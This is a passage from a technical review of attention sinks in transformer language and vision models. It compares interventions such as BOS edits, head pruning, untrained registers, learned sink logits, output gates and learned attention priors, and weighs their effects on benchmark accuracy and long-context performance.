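BOS Summary had the highest average for every model, but the comparison with scaling is not entirely fair, because Zhu and colleagues used one factor for all heads instead of choosing heads separately. On individual tests, the standard deviation across three runs was often as large as the gain. Results were mixed on POPE, which tests whether models report objects that are not in an image.

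Part of Llama's gain from BOS Summary makes up for a drop caused by chain-of-thought prompting. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, Llama scored 83.3% when it answered directly, 78.6% with chain-of-thought prompting and 84.0% with BOS Summary added. On QuAC, BOS Summary recovered only part of the loss. Its advantage on logic and mathematics is better evidence that the edit itself helps.

In the two Qwen models, the BOS vector after the edit varied between prompts at least as much as an ordinary token's vector. Zhu and colleagues tried to match each BOS vector to its source among 500 inputs. At the best layer, they succeeded 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL and 97% in Qwen3-VL, compared with 0.2% by chance. These models can therefore work well when the first token's content varies.

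The edit also weakened BOS as a sink. In Qwen3-VL, attention to BOS fell by an average of 52 percentage points, and nearly all of that attention went to the question and instructions. In the Gemma models given images, most of the lost attention went to the image. This is evidence about collapse because a model lost much of the attention on its usual sink and still answered more accurately. But the sink may have moved instead of disappearing. The question and instructions contain punctuation and other structural tokens, and Zhu and colleagues did not report attention to those tokens separately.

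Llama had the largest gain in accuracy, although its attention to BOS fell by only 2 points. One possible reason is that massive activations dominate the BOS vector, so adding an ordinary attention output hardly changes it after normalisation. If so, however, it is unclear how BOS could carry much information about the prompt. Zhu and colleagues measured the variation in BOS only in the Qwen models, and acknowledge that the fall in attention does not by itself explain the gains.

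Zhu and colleagues chose which layer to edit separately for each model and test, using 10% of the data, though accuracy was nearly the same for most layers. They note that *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* found only marginal gains from a similar mask change on questions about video and sound. When Zhu and colleagues kept the edit in place during light fine-tuning, accuracy was 0.7 to 3.1 points higher than after ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, each based on a single run. They tested only on standard benchmarks, without missing tokens or texts longer than the training length.

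### Removing heads that attend to the sink

If a head gives nearly all its attention to a sink with a short value vector, removing the head should do little harm. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*. For each input, they zeroed the outputs of selected heads and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They compared attention to the first token with 11 other ways of choosing the heads, based on attention patterns, value vectors or outputs. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping average accuracy within 1% of the original.

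| Model | Chosen by attention to first token | Chosen by best other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

The last column has an advantage because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues picked the best measure for each model after seeing the results. Even so, the average length of a head's output, relative to other heads in its layer, was the best measure for 8 of the 14 models. A head can produce a small output by attending to several tokens with short value vectors, and a head that attends strongly to the first token can still add something useful. Likewise, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* reports that removing heads with similar sink weights improved performance in some cases and reduced it in others.

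The heads that attend to the sink also change with the input. In OLMo 2 7B Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues marked the 15% of heads with the most attention to the first token. On MMLU, these were mostly in later layers and included more than 60% of the heads in layer 23. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, many were in early layers, including more than half the heads in layer 3. Choosing heads by the norm of their output vectors gave a more stable pattern. The study used only standard benchmarks, and its method chose heads separately for each input, which avoids much of the risk from distribution shift.

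Permanently removing heads is riskier. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) ranked heads by their attention to BOS on MMLU questions and removed the highest-ranked ones outside the first and last layers. The table shows the effect of removing 12.5%.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B, before | Gemma 3 4B, after | Qwen3 4B, before | Qwen3 4B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
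| Multiple choice, 8 tests | 64.8% | 64.1% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.2% | 26.3% | 86.1% | 31.7% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 34.8% | 34.1% | 75.0% | 54.3% |

The multiple-choice scores reflected little of the damage, as was also the case when researchers restricted models to a short window. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a quarter of the heads lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 67.3% to 63.1% but raised perplexity from 7.71 to 20.55. Sok and colleagues' method still preserved more mathematical ability than two standard pruning methods, which reduced Qwen3's GSM8K scores to 1.7% and 18.8%.

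Distribution shift may partly explain the loss in mathematics. Heads that are idle on MMLU questions may be active when a model writes out a solution, just as Guo and colleagues found a head in Llama 2 that was idle on Wikipedia but necessary for code. Choosing the heads on mathematical text and measuring GSM8K again would test this. The loss may also come from the longer outputs, since one early mistake can spoil a whole solution.

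These experiments do not show that a model can work without its sink. Removing a head that is usually switched off fixes its output at zero, and the sink usually kept that output close to zero already. The remaining heads can still use BOS. Sok and colleagues also note that BOS may be essential to the model even if some of the heads that attend to it are not.

### Moving the sink to an untrained token

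Image transformers treat each patch of an image as a token. The background patches that serve as sinks have very large activations and make the attention maps noisy. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) showed that register tokens added during training serve as the sinks instead. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) achieved much the same effect without retraining.

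"Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers" identified the neurons that create the outliers. It edited 10 of them in a version of OpenCLIP (a model that matches images with text) and 45 in DINOv2. The method adds a token that starts as a vector of zeros. For each selected neuron, it copies the highest activation in the image to the new token and sets the neuron's activation to zero everywhere else. The new token became the sink, and the outliers disappeared from the image patches. The same procedure with random neurons did not move the outliers.

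| DINOv2 | ImageNet accuracy | Objects located, VOC 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86.3% | 32.2% |
| Untrained register | 86.3% | 53.8% |
| Trained registers | 86.7% | 56.2% |

The large gain in locating objects came from a method that uses the model's internal features, where outlier patches cause problems. OpenCLIP barely improved on that test.

In a control experiment, Jiang and colleagues compared deleting the sink with moving it. When they set the neurons to zero without supplying a new token, OpenCLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs fell by about 20%. Accuracy was unchanged when they moved the activity to the new token. Both edits removed the outliers from the image, so the drop in accuracy came from having no replacement. OpenCLIP needs the outliers somewhere, but not on any particular patch. This comparison is clearer evidence than deletion alone, though it doesn't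 show whether the replacement helps by absorbing attention or by adding a vector.

In DINOv2, starting the new token with zeros, random numbers or the average patch gave similar results. The token still came to hold information about the image. A simple classifier given only this token identified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 73.3% for a patch in the centre of the image. The model may not use this information, though, since replacing trained registers with their averages left another DINOv2 model's accuracy unchanged.

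Jiang and colleagues evaluated the added register only on standard image benchmarks. They tested one kind of unusual input, photographs with a misleading word written on the object, but in that test they moved the outliers onto the patches containing the word instead of the register. The word then misled CLIP in 7.5% of cases, down from 50.5%, about the same result as covering the word in the image. Turning a patch into a sink therefore erases much of its content. The experiment doesn't show whether a separate register helps a model handle unfamiliar images. That would require comparing the model with the unmodified version on, for example, blurred or noisy photographs.

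## Replacing the token with an explicit parameter

A bias token can be absent, appear more than once or lose attention, while a trained parameter is the same for every input. Several designs therefore build the constant that the token supplies into the attention layer, or let the layer turn off its output so that it doesn't need the constant. Gates on the attention output can remove most of the sink and also lower prediction error, whereas a single learned number per head leaves some sinks in place. The evidence that removing sinks helps on longer inputs is weaker, because the designs that do better on those inputs also change other parts of the model.

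The table shows how each design changes a head's output for token i. Zᵢ is the softmax denominator, exp(sᵢ₁) + … + exp(sᵢᵢ), and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.

| Design | Output of the head |
|---|---|
| Standard softmax | Σ exp(sᵢⱼ)vⱼ / Zᵢ |
| Added constant | Σ exp(sᵢⱼ)vⱼ / (Zᵢ + 1) |
| Learned sink logit | Σ exp(sᵢⱼ)vⱼ / (Zᵢ + eᵇ) |
| Sigmoid attention | Σ σ(sᵢⱼ)vⱼ |
| Output gate | gᵢ ⊙ Σ exp(sᵢⱼ)vⱼ / Zᵢ |
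| Learned prior | Σ exp(sᵢⱼ + Kᵢⱼ)vⱼ / Σ exp(sᵢⱼ + Kᵢⱼ) |
| Registers | Standard softmax, with extra learned tokens in both sums |

### A larger denominator

Evan Miller proposed the smallest of these changes, which *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) calls off-by-one attention. It adds 1 to the softmax denominator, which has the same effect as adding a key with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. The weights on real tokens can then sum to less than 1, so a head can output a vector close to zero.

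But the head can do so only if every real score is far below zero. For the constant to get 80% of the weight, each score must be about −6 with 100 tokens and about −10.6 with 10,000. This may be why the change does not fully replace the first tokens. According to MIT HAN Lab, a small model trained with it still needed several initial tokens in its cache to stay stable. The GPT-2 model with a zero key and a zero value, described earlier, also kept its massive activations.

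OpenAI's gpt-oss models replace the 1 with eᵇ, where b is a number that each head learns. According to *Heads of Security* (2026), the model computes the weights with b as an additional score, then discards b's share without rescaling the rest. b remains available if BOS is omitted or the first tokens are evicted, and in sliding-window layers it remains available after those tokens leave the window. Rotary embeddings do not rotate it.

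More keys can still weaken it. If cᵢ is the output of standard softmax and Lᵢ = ln Zᵢ, the new output is:

oᵢ = σ(Lᵢ − b)cᵢ

This is the gate formula for an implicit sink with a value of zero, except that b is the same for every query. Lᵢ rises with the number of keys, so an explicit sink loses weight as keys are added, just as a sink token does. For example, a sink with 80% of the weight against 4,096 equally scored keys has only 20% against 65,536.

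The fixed score may also explain why this design removes fewer sinks than a learned key, whose score varies with the query. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave each head of a 10-billion-parameter model a learned logit. It absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Perplexity did not improve consistently, so they left the logit out of their final design. In the much smaller models of Gu and colleagues, a learned key with a value of zero completely replaced the first token as the sink. The models also differ in other ways, including MiniMax's sparse attention, so the comparison is only suggestive.

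### A learned logit at a million tokens

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested a learned logit on very long inputs. They trained a 600-million-parameter model to read a collection of documents and output the code of the document that answers a question. The basic model saw 256 documents at a time in training, while the version with a learned logit in each layer trained on simulated collections of 128 to 5,000. The table gives the percentage of correct first choices on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. The largest collection contains about a million tokens.

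| Version | 1,000 documents | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2 | 64.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 |
| Learned sink logit | 93.2 | 58.0 | 14.5 | 1.0 |
| Scores multiplied by a factor that grows with log N | 95.2 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |
| Later layers see only 256 selected documents | 98.2 | 91.8 | 86.5 | 78.5 |

The sink logit hardly helped, but both methods that reduce competition between documents did. A sink shrinks every document's weight by the same factor, so it cannot increase the right document's weight relative to the others.

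Unfamiliar rotations cannot explain the collapse, because position numbers restart with each document and the question always begins at position 300. On another dataset, MS MARCO, the right document's share of one late layer's output fell from 91% with 500 documents to 1% with 10,000. The length of that output fell by only 36%, so other documents had replaced the right one.

Each document also begins with its own BOS token, so the question could have attended to thousands of duplicate sinks. If these had received most of the attention and had short value vectors, the output should have shrunk much more. The result is therefore evidence that a long-context failure can come mainly from competition among content tokens, but it does not show that an explicit sink is useless when rotation is the problem.

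### Sigmoid attention

Sigmoid attention gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the other tokens. A head can set every weight close to zero, so Ran-Milo's necessity theorem does not apply. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in their sigmoid models.

Without a shared denominator, extra tokens do not dilute the weight on a matching one, but small weights on irrelevant tokens add up, so removing the sink still leaves a dependence on text length. A token with a score of −10 gets a weight of about 0.000045, so 8,000 such tokens have a total weight of 0.36 and 64,000 have 2.9. A head that outputs almost nothing on short texts could therefore produce a large output on long ones, unless its scores fall as the text grows.

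### A gate on the attention output

An output gate multiplies what the head has read by a factor computed from the current token's vector xᵢ:

gᵢ = σ(W_g xᵢ)

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared many versions of this idea in models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. They trained each model on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest entry in each layer's output, averaged over layers.

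| Gate | Attention to first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| One per entry of each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| One per entry, restricted to 0.5–1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

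The two gates that nearly remove the sink act on each head separately and can close for individual tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7-billion-parameter models, so it does not depend on one team's training set-up. Gating the value vectors cut the largest activation by almost 90% but left much of the sink, which is further evidence that sinks do not require massive activations.

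Gating can lower perplexity without removing the sink. The gate shared by all heads achieved 85% of the best gate's improvement while 30.1% of attention still went to the first token. The gate whose value could not fall below 0.5 achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement with the sink almost intact.

Qiu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to non-linearity. In standard attention, only a weighted average separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so the two act as one linear map of limited rank. A gate between them makes the map more expressive. Normalising each head's output, which is also non-linear, lowered perplexity to 5.847 with almost no extra parameters. A gate after the output matrix had almost no effect.

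Gates also made training more stable. With a high learning rate, an ungated 1.7-billion-parameter model diverged, while the gated version trained normally and reached a lower perplexity. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations reduce rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic.

Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, examined what a trained gate removes. They split the attention output of a gated 1-billion-parameter model into patterns across token positions and compared the sink-like patterns, which matched attention to the most-attended tokens, with the rest. The gate removed about 95% of the squared size of both groups. After they put all entries of the output on the same scale, the sink-like patterns kept 74% of their strength and the others 94.5%. Averaging the gate over a head's entries nearly eliminated this difference. A single gate per head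 prevents sinks almost as well as a separate gate for each entry, so this selectivity is probably not what prevents them.

### The gated models on longer inputs

To test longer inputs, Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, raised the rotary base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then used YaRN to extend the context length to 128,000 tokens. The table shows the models' scores on RULER, the long-text benchmark described earlier.

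| Model | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungated, before YaRN | 88.89 | 85.88 | 83.15 | 79.50 | – | – |
| Gated, before YaRN | 90.56 | 87.11 | 84.61 | 79.77 | – | – |
| Ungated, with YaRN | 82.90 | 71.52 | 61.23 | 37.94 | 37.51 | 31.65 |
| Gated, with YaRN | 88.13 | 80.01 | 76.74 | 72.88 | 66.60 | 58.82 |

With YaRN, the gated model scores 58.82 at 128,000 tokens and the ungated one 31.65, which is the comparison usually quoted. The gap is even larger at 32,000 tokens, at 35 points, although both models had trained at that length and scored almost equally there before YaRN. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the gated model lost 14 points and the ungated one only 6. The gate seems to protect the model from YaRN's change to its rotations, but there is no sign in the results that it slows the decline with length itself.

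Qiu and colleagues hypothesise a similar explanation. An ungated model relies on its sink to control how much each head contributes, and the sink may not adapt when YaRN changes the rotations without retraining. A gate computed from the current token does not depend directly on those rotations. The researchers acknowledge that they have no rigorous theory of how sinks affect length generalisation.

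### Learned attention priors

Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, keep the sink but separate it from the first token's content. They start from the fact that softmax weights p solve an optimisation problem. The weights should favour high scores without moving too far from a default distribution π, called the prior:

minimise −Σ pⱼsⱼ + KL(p ‖ π)

KL measures how far p is from π. The solution is pⱼ ∝ πⱼ exp(sⱼ), which is standard attention when π is uniform. If all the scores are equal, the weights equal the prior, so a head with a uniform prior averages over all tokens equally, and one whose prior peaks at the first token attends mostly to that token.

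Their design, GOAT, learns the logarithm of the prior, up to a constant, and adds it to the scores:

Kᵢⱼ = r(i − j) + u(j)

In GOAT, the function r replaces rotary embeddings with a sum of sine and cosine waves that depends on the distance between tokens. The function u gives each key position its own bias and can include a separate term for the first token. In a model with 125 million parameters, u developed a sharp spike at the first position, so the model still had a sink. Unlike with the logit in gpt-oss, the first token's value vector still passes into the head's output, and evicting the token would still remove its key.

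Litman and Guo trained two models with 1.23 billion parameters on texts of 2,048 tokens. The table shows their perplexity.

| Text length | RoPE | GOAT |
|---|---|---|
| 2k (training length) | 20.82 | 20.75 |
| 4k | 28.53 | 21.04 |
| 8k | 89.45 | 22.69 |
| 16k | 417.43 | 24.77 |

This is a large improvement with no loss of performance within the training length, but the explicit sink is only one of three changes. GOAT also stops rotating content vectors, so unfamiliar distances can add only a bounded amount to a score and cannot reverse a match between a query and a key. The function u also includes a term that grows steadily with position and can favour recent tokens, which limits the attention given to distant ones.

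An older method, ALiBi, lowers each score in proportion to distance and has no separate sink term. In Litman and Guo's smaller models, ALiBi's perplexity, like GOAT's, stayed flat on long texts, so stable perplexity doesn't require an explicit sink. Within the training length, GOAT's perplexity was 1.55 points lower. An explicit sink might still help with retrieval, where GOAT remained nearly perfect far beyond its training length and fixed distance penalties reduce attention to distant items. Litman and Guo report no comparison that removes only the sink term, so its contribution is unknown.

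GOAT's sink is also subject to dilution. If the scores carry no information and the sink's lead over every other token is at least δ, Litman and Guo prove that the other L − 1 tokens receive at most:

(L − 1) / (e^δ + L − 1)

The lead must grow with ln L to keep this share constant. They consider this growth easy to learn, but a model trained only on short texts may not have learned how large the lead should be on long ones.

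### Trained registers in image models

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues trained registers that replace background patches as sinks. The model discards the registers at the end. Unlike a learned logit, a register passes through every layer and can collect information from the image.

Registers move massive activations off the image patches but don't eliminate the need for them, much as massive activations remained in the GPT-2 model with a learned sink token. In image models, the move is still useful because it leaves the patches with cleaner features, which helps with locating objects much more than with classifying images.

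An image with more patches is the equivalent of a longer text. Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of patches but adds no registers. If every attention score stayed the same, registers that received 80% of the attention would then receive 50%. Registers should therefore protect a model against images with unusually little background, but not necessarily against higher resolutions.

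### Released models

Several developers released models with explicit sinks or gates in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Developer | Design |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Learned sink logit |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | Learned sink logit |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | Output gate |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Output gate in its softmax layers |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | Neither |

According to MIT HAN Lab, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) credits Xiao and colleagues for the idea. Su and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash as using the same design, and Kim and colleagues report the gate in Qwen3-Next. MiniMax-M3 uses the sparse attention of Lai and colleagues, who found that its heads attend strongly to the first token even though nothing forces the model to select it.

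Developers may have made these choices for reasons other than better length generalisation. *Affine-Scaled Attention* gives training stability as the reported benefit in gpt-oss. Xiao also suggests that the learned logit helps OpenAI compress the weights to four bits, because large outliers make this difficult.

### The million-token question

Kimi K3 accepts inputs of a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention, which carries a fixed-size memory from token to token and so needs no softmax. The other 24 use softmax attention with an output gate, and the model has no position encoding. Rizwan and colleagues point out that researchers had measured sinks in gated models only up to 128,000 tokens, while Moonshot's report on Kimi K3 gives benchmark scores but no sink measurements.

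*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* sets out a plan for testing Kimi K3 at seven context lengths from 4,000 to a million tokens, but its results come from models with about one million parameters, trained on a laptop on sequences of 96 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 768. In the planned test, an average sink weight below 0.05 at every length will count as a fix, and one above 0.20 at any length will count as a failure.

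Rizwan and colleagues trained four kinds of model. The first used softmax and rotary embeddings, and the second added an output gate. The third imitated Kimi K3, with three linear layers for every gated softmax layer. The fourth also let each layer choose among the outputs of earlier blocks, instead of receiving their sum.

The models had to find a key in a sequence and return the value paired with it. The sequence also contained three distractor pairs, and the rest was partly random filler. Guessing among all 12 possible values gives 8.3% accuracy, and guessing among the values present in the sequence gives 25%. The table's figures are averages over three training runs.

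| Model | Sink weight, 96 tokens | Sink weight, 768 | Largest activation, 96 | Recall, 96 | Recall, 384 | Recall, 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.316 | 0.126 | 74.9 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 26.3% |
| Softmax with gate | 0.261 | 0.103 | 36.2 | 28.1% | 30.5% | 31.8% |
| Hybrid | 0.183 | 0.075 | 97.9 | 6.0% | 9.9% | 7.3% |
| Hybrid with choice of earlier blocks | 0.202 | 0.046 | 38.9 | 5.7% | 9.1% | 7.0% |

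The gate seems to reduce the sink slightly, but the three runs of the plain softmax model, which differed only in random seed, had sink weights of 0.455, 0.089 and 0.405. The highest gated run exceeded two of these. A researcher who trained each model only once could have concluded that the gate removes the sink, has no effect, or makes it several times stronger.

With a spread this large, it would take more than 90 runs of each model for an average difference of 0.055 to reach twice its standard error. Rizwan and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive. The same caution applies to a difference they attribute to the filler. In single runs, the sink weight was 0.095 when 15% of the filler was random and 0.438 when half of it was, but two of the plain model's runs differed by slightly more than that even though their filler was the same.

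Training had barely closed the gate. Its average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the large models of Qiu and colleagues. The experiment therefore does not contradict their result, which is also far larger than this spread.

Changing the training task had a much clearer effect. When Rizwan and colleagues trained the plain softmax model to predict only the final answer rather than every token, the sink weights were 0.051, 0.046 and 0.050. Recall was 33.3%, about the same as before. This supports the view that sinks form because heads must produce an output at many positions where they have nothing useful to read.

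The recall results provide little evidence about longer inputs. The hybrids performed at or below chance, probably because their simplified linear layers lacked a step that the real ones use to overwrite old information. The softmax models scored only slightly above 25% at any length, so they had little recall ability to lose. At 768 tokens, the gated model scored 5.5 points higher than the plain model, but the standard deviation across the plain model's runs was 8.6 points.

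Rizwan and colleagues also conclude that sinks and uneven reading are separate problems, because the gated model had the weaker sink but depended more on the answer's position at a sequence length of 768 tokens. Their figures conflict on whether it did depend more on position. The gated model's recall rose from about 22% for answers in the first tenth of the sequence to about 50% in the last tenth. When the results are grouped by quarters, however, its recall was 35.7% in the first quarter and 35.9% in the last, while the plain model's rose from 20.6% to 35.8%.

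### Does removing the sink improve length generalisation?

Su and colleagues list better performance on long inputs among the consistent benefits of gating, but they note that the field has no standard way to evaluate it. Two of the designs above had a clear advantage on longer inputs, but the missing sink is not the only explanation in either case. GOAT has an explicit sink and a different position encoding. RoPE-ID also improved results on long inputs, and it is designed to protect the sink, so better length generalisation does not require removing sinks.

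The best evidence that removing sinks helps comes from output gates, but a gate also adds non-linearity, reduces massive activations and lets each head shut off its output directly. Any of these changes could make a model more tolerant of YaRN. Wertheimer and colleagues credit YaRN with preserving sinks, while Qiu and colleagues suspect that it disrupts them. Measuring the ungated model's sink weight at 32,000 tokens, before and after YaRN, would show which is right in this case.

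Two of the gates that Qiu and colleagues designed could help separate the explanations. The gate restricted to values between 0.5 and 1 adds non-linearity but leaves 45.1% of attention on the first token. The gate on the value vectors greatly reduces massive activations but leaves 29.7% of attention there. Researchers could train models with each gate to a context length of 32,000 tokens, then extend it with YaRN, using several seeds. If either model performed as well after extension as the model with almost no sink, removing the sink could not be the main reason for the improvement. If both degraded as much as the ungated model, the likely cause would be the sink or the lack of an off switch.
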